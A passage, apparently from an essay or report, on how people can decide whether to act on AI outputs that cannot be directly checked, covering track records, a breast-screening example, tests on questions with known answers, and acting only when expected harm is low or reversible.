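When the outcome is years away, the remaining choice is to rely on the AI's track record. That record should come from several hospitals or other settings, include cases like the ones at hand, and show results for each important group. The overseer can't use it to identify which outputs are wrong, so it suits decisions in which some errors are tolerable, such as offering an additional scan, but is a poor basis for removing a healthy-looking organ. When breast-screening readers saw nothing in the place an AI had marked, they mostly overruled it, whether or not it was right. A service that wants to act on such flags has to decide in advance what level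 of measured risk justifies a follow-up, because readers can't judge each flag by looking.

For some outputs, none of these checks exists. An AI might recommend a policy for its effects over the next 30 years, or argue that a more advanced AI system will be safe. An overseer can ask for a version that is easier to test, such as predictions that can be checked within a year. Researchers can also test the system on old questions with known answers that it could not have learned in training. Success on these tests is only weak evidence that the system is right about the original question, but failure would be a good reason not to rely on the system.

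If nothing in an output can be tested, a person's approval establishes who is responsible but does not make the output more likely to be right. Whether to act on it should then depend on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose acting on a wrong recommendation would do nine times as much harm as acting on a right one would do good. Acting makes sense only if the recommendation has at least a 90% chance of being right, and nobody can show that it does without a test or a relevant track record. An organisation can still try the idea on a small scale, where it can measure the result and undo the damage. If the action can't be undone, the organisation should wait until someone finds a way to check the recommendation.
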